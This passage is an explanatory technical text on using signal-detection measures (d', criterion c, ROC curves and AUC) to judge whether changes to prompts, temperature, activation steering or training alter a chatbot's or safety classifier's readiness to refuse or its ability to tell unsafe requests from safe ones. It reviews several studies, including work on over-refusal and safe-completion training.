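The 12 unsafe and 4 safe requests in the second column are reversals, which a lower threshold on the same scores can't produce. These reversals don't show up in the overall rates. The permissive setting has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the cautious one has 80% and 10%. Between the two settings, d' barely changes, from 2.17 to 2.12, while c falls from 0.56 to 0.22, as we would expect if the engineer had only lowered the threshold.

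Random variation could explain some of these reversals, and the repeated run gives an estimate of the most to expect. A request's score must fall from above the higher threshold to below the lower one to cause a reversal by chance, but it only has to fall below the higher threshold for the request to lose its flag in a repeat of the permissive setting. So if the scores vary equally at both settings, a pure threshold change should produce, on average, no more reversals than the repeat produces lost flags. If 5 requests lost their flags in the repeat, 16 reversals would be strong evidence that the change did more than move the threshold.

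If both settings produce scores, the engineer can check directly whether the change reordered the texts. In Laubrock's experiment, before assistant training, raising the stated share of AI texts shifted the models' scores by almost the same amount for every text, which is equivalent to moving a threshold. After assistant training, the shift varied much more between texts, with a standard deviation of up to 3.14 in log-odds, compared with at most 0.33 before. Some of this increase arose because the trained models' scores were more spread out in general, and stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the texts. But an uneven shift can move one text above another that used to score higher.

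#### Comparing with the old ROC curve

Reversals show that the scores or verdicts have changed, but not whether discriminability has changed. To test that, the engineer checks whether the new operating point lies on the ROC curve of the old scores.

Suppose the classifier's old scores have a d' of 2, and its threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a hit rate of 50%. After a change to its instructions, the rates are 5% and 55%. Lowering the threshold under the old instructions until the false-alarm rate reached 5% would have raised the hit rate to 64%. The operator would therefore have caught more unsafe requests by changing only the threshold.

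The nine-point gap is an estimate, and a bootstrap can measure its uncertainty. The engineer draws test requests at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, then recalculates the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an interval for the gap. Each repetition should use the same draw for both settings and recalculate the matching false-alarm rate, since that rate is uncertain too. If the set contains several versions of one request, such as translations, the engineer should draw them as a group, as Laubrock did with texts derived from the same original. Treating them as independent would usually make the interval too narrow.

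With a separate set of 200 unsafe requests at each setting, the interval would extend about ten points either side of the estimate and include zero, even if the false-alarm rates were known exactly. Testing both settings on the same 200 requests would usually narrow the interval.

### Sample sizes at low false-alarm rates

Safe requests are easier to collect than unsafe ones, but an operator who wants very few false alarms needs to test a great many safe requests. Five false alarms in 5,000 safe requests is a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 0.23%. Even with no false alarms in 5,000 requests, the true rate could be about 0.07%.

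Across the interval for five false alarms, z(false-alarm rate) runs from about −3.4 to −2.8, so the estimate of d' is uncertain by about 0.6 in total, even if the hit rate is known exactly.

An engineer needs about 47,000 safe requests per setting to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, using separate samples for each setting and the usual 5% significance level. Published comparisons can be far smaller. Gupta and Tanwisuth, for example, tested three of the most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so a single verdict changes an error rate by at least three percentage points.

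### Testing for no change

A small test will often find no significant change in d', but that isn't evidence that d' stayed the same. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, researchers trained four models to recommend an action more readily and measured discriminability as the slope of a curve relating each model's "yes" answers to the strength of the evidence. None of the slopes changed significantly, but Mistral-24B's fell from 0.59 to 0.42, a loss of 29%. That drop wasn't significant because it was less than twice its estimated error.

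An equivalence test assumes that a change is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and concludes that the change is negligible only if the data rule out anything larger. Usually this means that the 90% confidence interval for the change must lie entirely within the margin. If the margin is three percentage points and the interval for the change in hit rate runs from −4 to +2, the change is neither statistically significant nor shown to be negligible, and the researcher needs more data.

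*Sensitivity or Criterion?* also reports equivalence tests, which limited the change in slope to 0.12 in either direction for two of the four models. The tests were inconclusive for the other two, which included Mistral-24B. For the two models with conclusive results, 0.12 is about a sixth of one's slope before training (0.75) but a third of the other's (0.36), so the result is weaker for the second.

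The same study found the AUC unchanged to within 0.02 on five other benchmarks, but a change that small can still matter at low false-alarm rates. For a classifier with a d' of 2 and equally wide bell curves, a change of up to 0.02 corresponds to a d' between about 1.8 and 2.2. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the hit rate could be from 10% to 19%. The AUC averages over every false-alarm rate, including many that no operator would accept, so a margin on the hit rate at the intended false-alarm rate is more useful for a safety classifier.

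Testing against such a margin takes more data. With a hit rate near 84% and a margin of three points, an engineer would need about 2,600 unsafe requests per setting, again on separate samples, for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when nothing has changed. The engineer should also fix the margin before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the data satisfy. In his study of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, Cacioli derived his margins from simulations and registered them in advance. The AUC then changed by several times the largest margin.

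### One operating point and the shape of the curve

The comparison with the old curve requires scores. A chatbot that only answers or refuses gives the engineer a single operating point per setting, and the engineer can't tell from one point which curve it lies on. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* explains that every measure of accuracy calculated from a single point has its own ROC curve, which connects all the points with the same value on that measure.

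A single point, such as a false-alarm rate of 16% and a hit rate of 84%, fits several different predictions equally well. If the false-alarm rate fell to 2.3%, the hit rate would be 50% if d' stayed the same, 70% if accuracy on a balanced test stayed the same, and 12% if the ratio of hits to false alarms stayed the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth have one point per type of system prompt and draw their curves by assuming that both distributions are equally wide.

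Choosing the wrong curve can make a change in criterion look like a change in discriminability. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes a long-running example. People judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises accept believable conclusions more readily. Many studies used an index that assumes a straight ROC curve and inferred that believability affects how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Dube and colleagues then collected confidence ratings and found that the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curved ROC, so believability had changed only people's readiness to accept a conclusion. The problem is widespread in memory research too. In *Empirical Recognition Memory Data Reveal Type-I Error Rates of Different Sensitivity Measures*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein report that, in simulations, all the commonly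 used measures of discriminability were confounded with response bias, and the only valid measure was a version they had proposed themselves.

#### Ratings and real changes of criterion

Confidence ratings provide several operating points from one experiment. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains the method for airport screeners. The screeners rate each bag on a six-point scale from "certainly absent" to "certainly present", and the researcher places a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring ratings, which gives five points. Alternatively, the researcher can get the screeners to actually change their criterion, for example by paying more for each hit or telling them to be more conservative.

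When a classifier's stored scores are fixed, moving its threshold exactly retraces the curve obtained by sweeping a threshold over those scores. Giving a person or chatbot a new instruction may not retrace their ratings curve, so a ratings curve from one setting can't show that the instruction moves only the criterion. The curve provides a baseline, and the engineer still has to give the instruction and see whether the new point lies on it. Different ways of collecting responses from people may also produce different curves. Malmberg and Xu, in *The influence of averaging and noisy decision strategies*, discuss a report that the slope differed between confidence ratings and judgments of whether one remembers something or merely knows it, although many theories of memory predict the same curve for both.

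Two studies of fake identity documents show why ratings are useful. When fakes are rare, people miss more of them. In *You shall not pass*, participants rated each document on a six-point scale, and the ROC curves showed that rarity affected their criterion much more than discriminability. *When experience does not promote expertise* calculated d' from error rates and found it significantly lower when fakes were rare, although rarity explained only about 1% of the variation. The two results need not conflict, because moving the criterion can change the calculated d' when the distributions differ in width.

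Researchers can sometimes obtain a score from a model that normally gives only a one-word answer. Laubrock compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the answers "human" and "AI". In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave more than 95% of the texts the same answer, so the answers alone were of little use for measuring discriminability, but the probabilities still ranked the texts. A developer with access to a chatbot's probabilities could try the same with the first words of a refusal.

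### Changes the tests can miss

A change that moves only the threshold should pass all of these tests, given enough data, but passing one of them doesn't show that only the threshold moved. In the reversal example, both settings have nearly the same d', yet 12 unsafe requests that used to be blocked now get through. An attacker could exploit those 12, even though the classifier catches more unsafe requests overall.

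Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose a new instruction raises the hit rate from 84% to 93% for requests about biology and lowers it from 84% to 75% for requests about hacking, while the false-alarm rate stays at 16% for both. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the overall operating point doesn't move. Testing each topic separately would expose the change, but opposite effects could still cancel out between kinds of request within a topic, and smaller groups give wider intervals. Comparing each request's verdicts before and after the change helps, because at least nine in every hundred unsafe hacking requests must have lost their flag.

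The reversal count can also miss changes that do more than move the threshold. A cautious setting could keep every flag from the permissive one and add new flags at random. This would produce no reversals, but the new operating point would fall below the old ROC curve, because a lower threshold would have flagged the most suspicious of the remaining requests first.

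## Changing refusals through instructions

A system prompt could change how readily a chat model refuses, how well it tells unsafe requests from safe ones, or both. To find out which, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts.

They wrote 72 prompts, nine in each of eight families. One family prioritised answering, and another prioritised refusing unsafe requests. The others emphasised asking clarifying questions, having sufficient evidence, giving safe partial help, ranking conflicting instructions, separating instructions from quoted text, and analysing harmful text without acting on it. Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity. "Be safety-first when responding" is a vague prompt from the refusal family. Explicit prompts state concrete conditions for refusing, and prompts with a fallback also cover uncertain cases.

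Ten open-weight models received 850 requests under every prompt, 600 of them unsafe. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which contains both safe requests that sound dangerous and unsafe ones for contrast. The other three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) received only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest.

Prompt family explained much more of the variation in the criterion (c) than in discriminability (d'). Partial eta squared was .286 for c and .080 for d'. This measure is the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the statistical model leaves unexplained. The average c was lowest under the refusal prompts, at .302, and highest under the answering prompts, at .553. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts.

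Clearer prompts also lowered c. The error rates in the last two columns of the table are illustrations calculated from the averages with the standard formulas, not observed rates.

| Clarity of the prompt | c | d' | Implied hit rate | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | .506 | 2.36 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | .435 | 2.35 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with fallback | .363 | 2.41 | 80% | 5.8% |

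From the first row to the last, the models refuse about five more unsafe requests and about one more safe request per hundred of each. Lowering a threshold on fixed scores would have had nearly the same effect. Clarity had no significant effect on d'. The study includes no equivalence test, but its published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference in d' between vague and fallback prompts, so an average rise of much more than 0.1 is unlikely.

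### How much the prompts changed discriminability

Prompt family had a statistically significant effect on d', though the effect was small by the study's measure. The prompts therefore changed more than the criterion, so selective influence in the strict sense fails.

The effect on d' may also be larger than the comparison of .080 with .286 suggests. Partial eta squared depends on noise as well as on the size of an effect. d' is noisier than c, because a random error in the hit rate or the false-alarm rate shifts d' twice as much as it shifts c.

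Both c and d' are measured in standard deviations, and their largest reported gaps between prompt families are similar, at 0.25 for c and 0.21 for d'. The average d' was 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under the evidence prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, raising d' from 2.25 to 2.46 would increase the hit rate from 73% to 79%, which most operators would welcome.

The gap in d' is less dependable. Comparing the highest and lowest of eight averages exaggerates both gaps, especially the noisier one. Most other differences in d' between families were not significant, and their direction varied from model to model. The study gives good evidence that prompts move the criterion more predictably than discriminability, but weaker evidence that they barely affect discriminability.

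Part of the gap in d' could also be an artefact, since a stricter criterion can raise d' by itself when the evidence for safe and unsafe requests differs in spread. The criteria of the answering and evidence prompt families differed by at most 0.25, so this effect could explain the whole gap between them only if the evidence for unsafe requests varied at least 2.4 times as much as the evidence for safe ones.

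### What the prompts said

The paper's example of its fallback level is an instruction to refuse by default when unsure, but none of the 72 prompts in its appendix contains it. In the refusal family, all three fallback prompts instruct the model to ask a clarifying question when the case is unclear. The study therefore shows how models respond to various safety priorities, but not how they respond to an instruction to refuse when unsure.

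Clarity is also hard to separate from the mention of refusal. None of the 24 vague prompts mentions refusing or declining, but 15 of the 24 fallback prompts do. Even in the answering family, one fallback prompt instructs the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. The steady fall in c could come from these additions rather than from clarity. An experiment could separate the two by making prompts clearer without mentioning refusal.

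### Which responses count as refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to sort each response into one of six categories without showing it the request. Only plain refusals counted as refusals in the calculation of d' and c. Under the model's instructions, a response that declined a request and offered a concrete alternative was safe help, and one that declined and asked for missing information was a clarifying question. If the request was unsafe, both kinds of response counted as misses.

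This rule can lower d' even when a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones equally well. Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones, which gives a d' of 2.49. A new prompt then leads it to replace some refusals of unsafe requests with safe alternatives, so that it plainly refuses only 65% of them. If nothing else changes, d' drops to 2.03 and c rises from 0.40 to 0.63, although the model gives no more harmful help than before. This might explain why d' was lower under the evidence and clarification prompts than under the answering prompts.

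A related study, *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request and compared the predictions with what they did. For the Claude and GPT models, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points depending on whether partial refusals counted as refusals. For Llama 3.1 405B, which tends either to refuse outright or to comply, it changed by 0.3 points. These figures measure how well models predict their own behaviour, not how well they tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but they suggest that a comparison between models can depend heavily on how refusal is defined.

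The automatic labels are another source of error. One human rater labelled 105 responses from the three most advanced models and agreed with the automatic label on 68.6% of them. Most of the disagreements were over responses the rater labelled as safe help. The rater gave 27 responses this label, and the automatic process labelled 15 of them as compliance, six as refusals and one as a clarifying question.

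Only the distinction between refusals and all other responses affects d' and c. According to the study's account of the disagreements, the rater and the automatic process differed on that distinction for 10 to 14 of the 105 responses. Agreement on it was therefore closer to 90% than 70%, but this figure comes from a single rater and does not cover the ten models that supplied most of the data.

The small samples for the three advanced models weaken conclusions about those models more than they weaken the main result. When those models were excluded, the contrast between prompt family's effects on c and d' was sharper, with a partial eta squared of .360 for c and .063 for d'.

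### Telling a model how common the signal is

Laubrock's authorship experiment used an instruction more like a threshold change. He told six models that an AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. If the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, someone who took it at face value would multiply the odds that any given text came from an AI by 16. On a natural-log scale, that adds 2.77 to every text's score, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold by 2.77.

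Raising the stated share changed the criterion by 1.19 on average and discriminability (d') by 0.14. Laubrock also made two changes to the prompt that gave no information about which answer was more likely. Swapping the order of the options changed d' by 0.16 on average, and adding a sentence that put the share at 50% changed it by 0.13. Raising the stated share therefore affected d' about as much as these two changes did. It seems to work like a threshold change combined with the small, unpredictable effects of any change to a prompt.

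The size of the threshold change is also hard to predict. Before assistant training, the models shifted by 6% to 51% of the expected 2.77. After it, five of the six shifted by more than 2.77. The assistant version of Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 when the sentence named the AI share first and by 5.61 when it named the human share first. Unlike lowering a classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, rewriting an instruction moves the threshold by an amount the operator has to measure.

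The models in this experiment judged authorship, not safety, and they were poor at it. Many of their d' values were close to zero and some were negative, while the average in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study was about 2.4. Safety training might also make a model respond differently to a statement about how many requests are dangerous. The same pattern therefore might not appear if an operator told a chatbot that one request in a thousand was unsafe.

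### Saturated answers

In 24 of Laubrock's 72 comparisons, the criterion c did not move because the answers were saturated (at least 98% were identical). For example, if a model answers "human" for every text at both stated shares, its hit and false-alarm rates are zero both times, so c cannot change even if the model has come much closer to answering "AI".

Saturation can distort d' as well when d' is calculated from hit and false-alarm rates, as it is in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study. The study's 13 models have 28 requests in common, eight unsafe and 20 safe. Each kind of prompt has three wordings, so each model gives 24 responses to unsafe requests and 60 to safe ones under each kind. Suppose a model refuses 22 of the 24 under one kind of prompt and 18 under another, but refuses none of the 60 under either kind. With the study's correction for rates of zero, d' falls from 3.7 to 3.0 and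 c rises by about 0.3.

A stricter threshold on unchanged scores could easily produce those counts. The true false-alarm rate might have fallen from 0.3% to 0.04%, a change far too small to detect in 60 responses. If so, d' would not have changed, and c would have risen by about 0.6. But because the measured false-alarm rate could not fall, the measured rise in c would be only half the true rise, and discriminability would falsely appear to drop. This problem affects the most capable models most, since they make few errors on a short test.

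Laubrock avoided this problem by calculating d' from the probabilities of the two answers. In his experiment, saturation is therefore a good reason to leave out comparisons when judging whether c moved, but not when judging whether d' did. So the 28 reliable changes in d' among all 72 comparisons are a better guide to how often discriminability changed than the three among the 14 unsaturated comparisons.

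Even without saturation, c may not measure how much evidence a model requires. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, researchers asked models whether an action was warranted, then reversed the question so that "No" became the answer in favour of acting. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No". A new system prompt could likewise change c by changing how a chatbot phrases its answers, even if the chatbot still needed the same evidence of danger.

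### Responses other than answering or refusing

Moving a threshold changes which requests a system flags, but not how it responds to them. The operator can use an instruction to ask for a different kind of response, such as a clarifying question or help that leaves out the dangerous details.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompting models to respond in a particular way made that kind of response more common. The figures below cover about 2.4 million responses and include a third set of requests, IHEval, which tests how models handle conflicting instructions.

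| Priority of the prompt | Response it asked for | Share under other prompts | Share under this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | Clarifying question | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Answering | Compliance | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refusing | Refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Safe help | Safe alternative or partial help | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Ranking of instructions | Keeping to the higher-ranked instruction | 1.3% | 9.1% |
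| Separating sources | Treating quoted text as data | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The clarifying prompts had the largest effect in percentage points. The true share of safe help may be higher than the table shows, at least for the advanced models, because the automatic labels matched only five of the 27 cases the human rater found.

A clarifying question can give the model better evidence for its decision. A nurse and a poisoner might send the same message about a lethal dose, and no threshold on that message's score could separate them. Their replies to a question might differ, although the poisoner could lie. The study scored single responses, so it can't show whether the questions led to better decisions.

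There is more evidence on partial help, but it comes from training rather than system prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Each response was scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward was the product of the two scores. The reward was therefore zero for a dangerous answer, however helpful, and low for a safe but useless refusal.

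The main example is a pair of requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse. It answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when given the more innocent version, but it pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

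Yuan and colleagues compared a model given this new training with one that differed only in its safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the other's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%. The new training made responses more helpful without making them less safe overall, but automatic grading showed that the new model gave slightly more unsafe responses to openly malicious requests.

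The miss rate does not measure how much harm each miss does, which also depends on the type of response. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5's reasoning version. The models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the gap is not all due to the new method. In the controlled comparison, unsafe responses also became less severe.

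## Changing temperature, internal activations and weights

Someone who runs a language model can change how it responds without rewriting the prompt, by adjusting its temperature, adding to its internal activations or retraining its weights. Any of these may change how readily the model refuses, how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or both.

### Temperature on a fixed score

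Temperature, written T, is a number by which a model divides its raw scores before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose a classifier has only two answers, "unsafe" and "safe", and m is the margin by which the raw score for "unsafe" exceeds the one for "safe". The probability of "unsafe" is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

This probability reaches 0.9 when m reaches about 2.2 × T. If an operator flags requests at a probability of 0.9 and raises T from 1 to 2, the threshold on the margin rises from about 2.2 to 4.4. The margins stay the same, so raising T changes only the threshold. An operator who flags at 0.5 would see no change, because p passes 0.5 when m passes 0 at any temperature.

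With three or more categories, changing the temperature can change how requests rank by their probability of being unsafe. Suppose one request has raw scores of 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for each of two other categories, and a second request has 2 for "unsafe" and 1 and −10 for the other two. At a temperature of 1, the first request has the higher probability of being unsafe, 79% against 73%. At a temperature of 4, the second request has the higher probability, 55% against 45%.

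Temperature also matters if the classifier draws its verdict at random according to p, as chatbots usually draw their words. This is equivalent to adding random noise to the margin before comparing it with zero, and a higher temperature means more noise. Suppose the margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −1 for safe requests and +1 for unsafe ones. A classifier that always gives the more probable verdict flags 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones. If it draws its verdicts at a temperature of 1, it flags about 70% of unsafe requests and 30% of safe ones, and discriminability (d') falls from 2 to about 1.

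### Temperature when a model writes

When a model writes a longer answer, each word it samples affects the words that follow, so temperature changes the text itself. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to refuse flipped more often between runs at higher temperatures. The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1. A flip rate doesn't show whether false alarms or misses became more common.

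*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) measured only misses. The researchers sampled 10,190 responses from the model Qwen2.5-7B at each of three temperatures, using harmful prompts that it refuses when it always picks the most probable next word. The share of coherent responses that were not refusals rose from 4.3% at a temperature of 1 to 6.2% at 2. Because the test left out harmful prompts that the model answers without random sampling, randomness could only add misses. On a full set of harmful prompts, randomness would also turn some answers into refusals, so the miss rate might rise less.

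The wording of the refusals also changed. About 76% of them began with a standard refusal phrase at a temperature of 1, compared with 51% at a temperature of 2. A study that identified refusals by their opening words would therefore greatly overstate the drop in refusals.

#### Why the AUC can rise while answers get worse

Cacioli tested whether sampling temperature works like a criterion. He had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which gave 168,000 answers. In this study, the AUC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher average log-probability than a wrong one. He predicted that temperature would shift the criterion (c) but change the AUC by at most 0.016.

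The criterion did shift, but the AUC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146 as the temperature increased from 0.1 to 2. His prediction covered temperatures only up to 1, and even over that range the AUC rose by at least 0.035 on the larger of his two question sets. The answers also got worse. Llama-3-8B before assistant training, for example, answered 59.2% of that set correctly at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest.

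The AUC can rise as accuracy falls because it compares only the answers the model gave. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at a low temperature, and a correct answer outscores a wrong one 75% of the time. Many of the wrong answers are plausible guesses that the model gives a high probability. At a high temperature, 26 of the correct answers turn into improbable strings of words. These new mistakes are easy to spot, because a correct answer outscores them 95% of the time. If nothing else changes, a correct answer now outscores a wrong one 83% of the time, although accuracy has fallen from 60% to 34%.

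Cacioli attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of scores at high temperatures. But stretching all the scores equally would not have changed the AUC, so temperature must also have changed how correct answers ranked against wrong ones.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Cacioli checked 1,200 of the automatic marks by hand and found that many correct answers had been marked wrong (a missed-match rate of 30%). He argues that this affects every temperature equally because the same questions produce the same wordy answers, but his main finding is that temperature changes the answers.

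The AUC can't rise this way when a classifier checks requests, because temperature doesn't change whether a request is safe. It can when the classifier checks a model's answers. If a higher temperature led the model to write more blatantly harmful text, the AUC could rise even though the classifier hadn't changed and more of the answers were harmful.

### Steering a model's activations

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations of one or more layers. Because the later layers do more than add and scale their inputs, steering can shift the margin between two answers by different amounts for different requests, and so change how the requests rank by that margin. If the later layers only added and scaled, the shift would be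 the same for every request, which is equivalent to moving a threshold.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* tests steering on decisions about whether to act. It uses a set of 1,880 questions called FLIPACT, each of which describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be a wise choice. The strength of the evidence for "Yes" comes from a formula:

evidence = |v| − |v + e|

Here v is how far the situation is from normal, and e is the change the tool would cause. A very dry room is at −2, and a humidifier adds 2, bringing it to 0, so the evidence is +2. A dangerously wet room is at +3, and the same humidifier takes it to 5, so the evidence is −2. The correct answer is "Yes" when the evidence is above zero.

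The researchers then fit a curve to each model's answers:

chance of "Yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (evidence − τ)))

The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not the tool's effect. The slope a measures discriminability, or how closely the model's answers follow the evidence. The crossing point τ is the amount of evidence at which the model answers "Yes" half the time. A positive τ means the model is too reluctant to recommend the tool.

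The smooth curve is a simplification, because the median share of "Yes" answers across 21 models jumped from 13% at an evidence score of −1 to 40% at 0 and rose only slightly after that. Nine of the models never reached 50%, so their crossing points were extrapolated from the fitted curve. The crossing point also behaves like c divided by d', so better discriminability alone brings it closer to zero.

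#### Steering and the decision to use a tool

The researchers found a direction in a model's activations by training a simple classifier to predict the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers from them. They then added this direction to the activations while the model worked on 600 examples from When2Call, which tests whether a model can tell when to call a software tool. Calling a tool was correct in half of the examples.

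| Model | Share of calls, before and after | c, before and after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 50% | 0.10 → 0.01 | +0.5 points |
| gemma-2-9b | 24% → 29% | 0.78 → 0.59 | +0.2 points |
| Mistral-24B | 37% → 55% | 0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 points |
| phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 points |

All five models became more likely to call a tool. However, the table can't show that steering left discriminability (d') unchanged. For each model, the researchers chose the steering strength that lowered c the most while keeping d' within 25% of its original value, which still allowed moderate changes in d'.

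The accuracy figures suggest that d' fell in at least two models. If d' had stayed the same and the bell curves were equally wide, phi-4's small change in c would have lowered its accuracy by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, but its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Mistral-24B's c moved closer to zero, which should have raised its accuracy under the same assumptions, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. In a separate analysis that used 50 labelled examples to choose the steering strength, Mistral-24B's d' fell by 17% on the same test.

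Steering came closer to changing only the criterion when the researchers tested it on the same kind of question they had used to derive the direction. They fitted the direction and strength on one half of FLIPACT and tested two models on the other. The criterion c fell from 0.75 to 0.42 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.57 to 0.39 in Qwen3.5-27B. Accuracy rose by 2.6 and 1.6 points respectively, and d' changed by at most 0.03 in either model.

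Even a pure change of criterion helps only if it goes in the right direction. On five tests, steering the five models in the table towards acting lowered their balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate) in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test and clearly raised it in two. When the researchers used 50 labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength, balanced accuracy improved in five combinations and got worse in one.

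Where the answer was a single word or letter, the researchers also tried simply adding a constant to its score, which is equivalent to changing the threshold. This matched or beat steering in 19 of 20 combinations and never clearly reduced accuracy. An operator who wants to change only the balance of errors therefore has little reason to steer activations if the model's answer scores are available.

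#### Training the shift into the weights

The researchers also used distillation to train four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. Each model learned to reproduce, without steering, its copy's next-word probabilities on 940 FLIPACT questions. Separately, they trained the same four models on the correct answers. The table gives results on the other half of FLIPACT before training, after distillation and after training on correct answers, in that order.

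| Model | Slope a | Crossing point τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 1.09 | 2.33 / −2.11 / −0.02 | 60% / 64% / 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 0.73 / 1.22 | 1.88 / 0.86 / 0.18 | 65% / 70% / 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 / 0.35 / 1.56 | 2.17 / 0.30 / −0.41 | 59% / 61% / 83% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 / 0.42 / 1.16 | 3.47 / 0.19 / 0.08 | 59% / 62% / 79% |

Distillation made all four models more likely to recommend the tool without significantly changing any slope, though two of the four equivalence tests were inconclusive. Distillation from a copy steered in a random direction had little effect.

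Much of the shift was a preference for the word "Yes". After training, Qwen3-8B acted more often than before under the original wording, but less often on the reversed questions, where "No" favours acting. This preference does not explain the whole shift, because on two tests with no "Yes" answer, Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-12b became more ready to act than copies that the researchers had trained only to favour "Yes".

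Training on correct answers changed both measures. The slope at least roughly doubled in three models and rose by about 60% in Qwen3.5-9B. The steeper slope explains only part of the drop in the crossing point. For Qwen3-8B, the slope change alone would have lowered the crossing point from 2.33 to about 1, but it actually fell to −0.02. The improvement in discriminability (d') was specific to FLIPACT. On other tests, d' rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

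### Steering against over-refusal

FLIPACT and When2Call measure how readily models act, not whether they refuse harmful requests. Declining to use a tool too often resembles refusing harmless requests, but safety training may affect the two behaviors differently. Studies of steering and refusal are more informative about safety if they report errors on both harmful and harmless requests.

In *OPIUM* (2026), adding a direction associated with refusal reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of compliance with 320 harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%. It also reduced the share of 318 harmless requests that the model answered in full from 56.3% to 38.4%. Lowering a classifier's threshold would also reduce both shares.

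The study's own method, which optimises steering for two goals at once, gave 27.5% and 61.3%. Both figures are better than the unsteered model's, and changing a threshold on fixed scores could not improve both. The gains are small, at 16 requests of each kind, and neither would be statistically significant if the requests had come from separate samples. The method also lost most of the extra protection that the ordinary direction provided.

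*OPIUM* counts partial help separately. With its method, the model gave a full or safe partial answer to 94.3% of the harmless requests, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether partial help counts as a false alarm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the share of full answers only slightly, from 39.0% under ordinary steering to 41.0%.

Other results are mixed. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) claims that its steering method makes models more helpful without making them less safe. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio input, steering somewhat reduced refusals of harmless requests but could also reduce refusals of harmful ones, as raising a threshold would.

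Some researchers also choose steering strength much as an operator chooses a threshold. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the smallest strength at which the model refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts, provided that refusals of harmless ones stay below a limit. This finds an acceptable operating point, but the researchers would also need the unsteered model's curve to learn whether steering improved discriminability.

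### Assistant training and what a model represents

Developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on judgments of its answers. Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B before and after this training and concluded that it had mainly changed the criterion. His estimates of d_a, the version of d' for unequal widths, differed by only 0.055. But the AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.773, a drop about four times the largest change he counted as negligible in his temperature test. The AUC is more reliable here because of the doubts about his d_a formula, and it suggests that discriminability fell too.

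Laubrock compared what models represent internally with what they answer when asked whether a human or an AI wrote the German texts. To examine the internal representations, he trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations.

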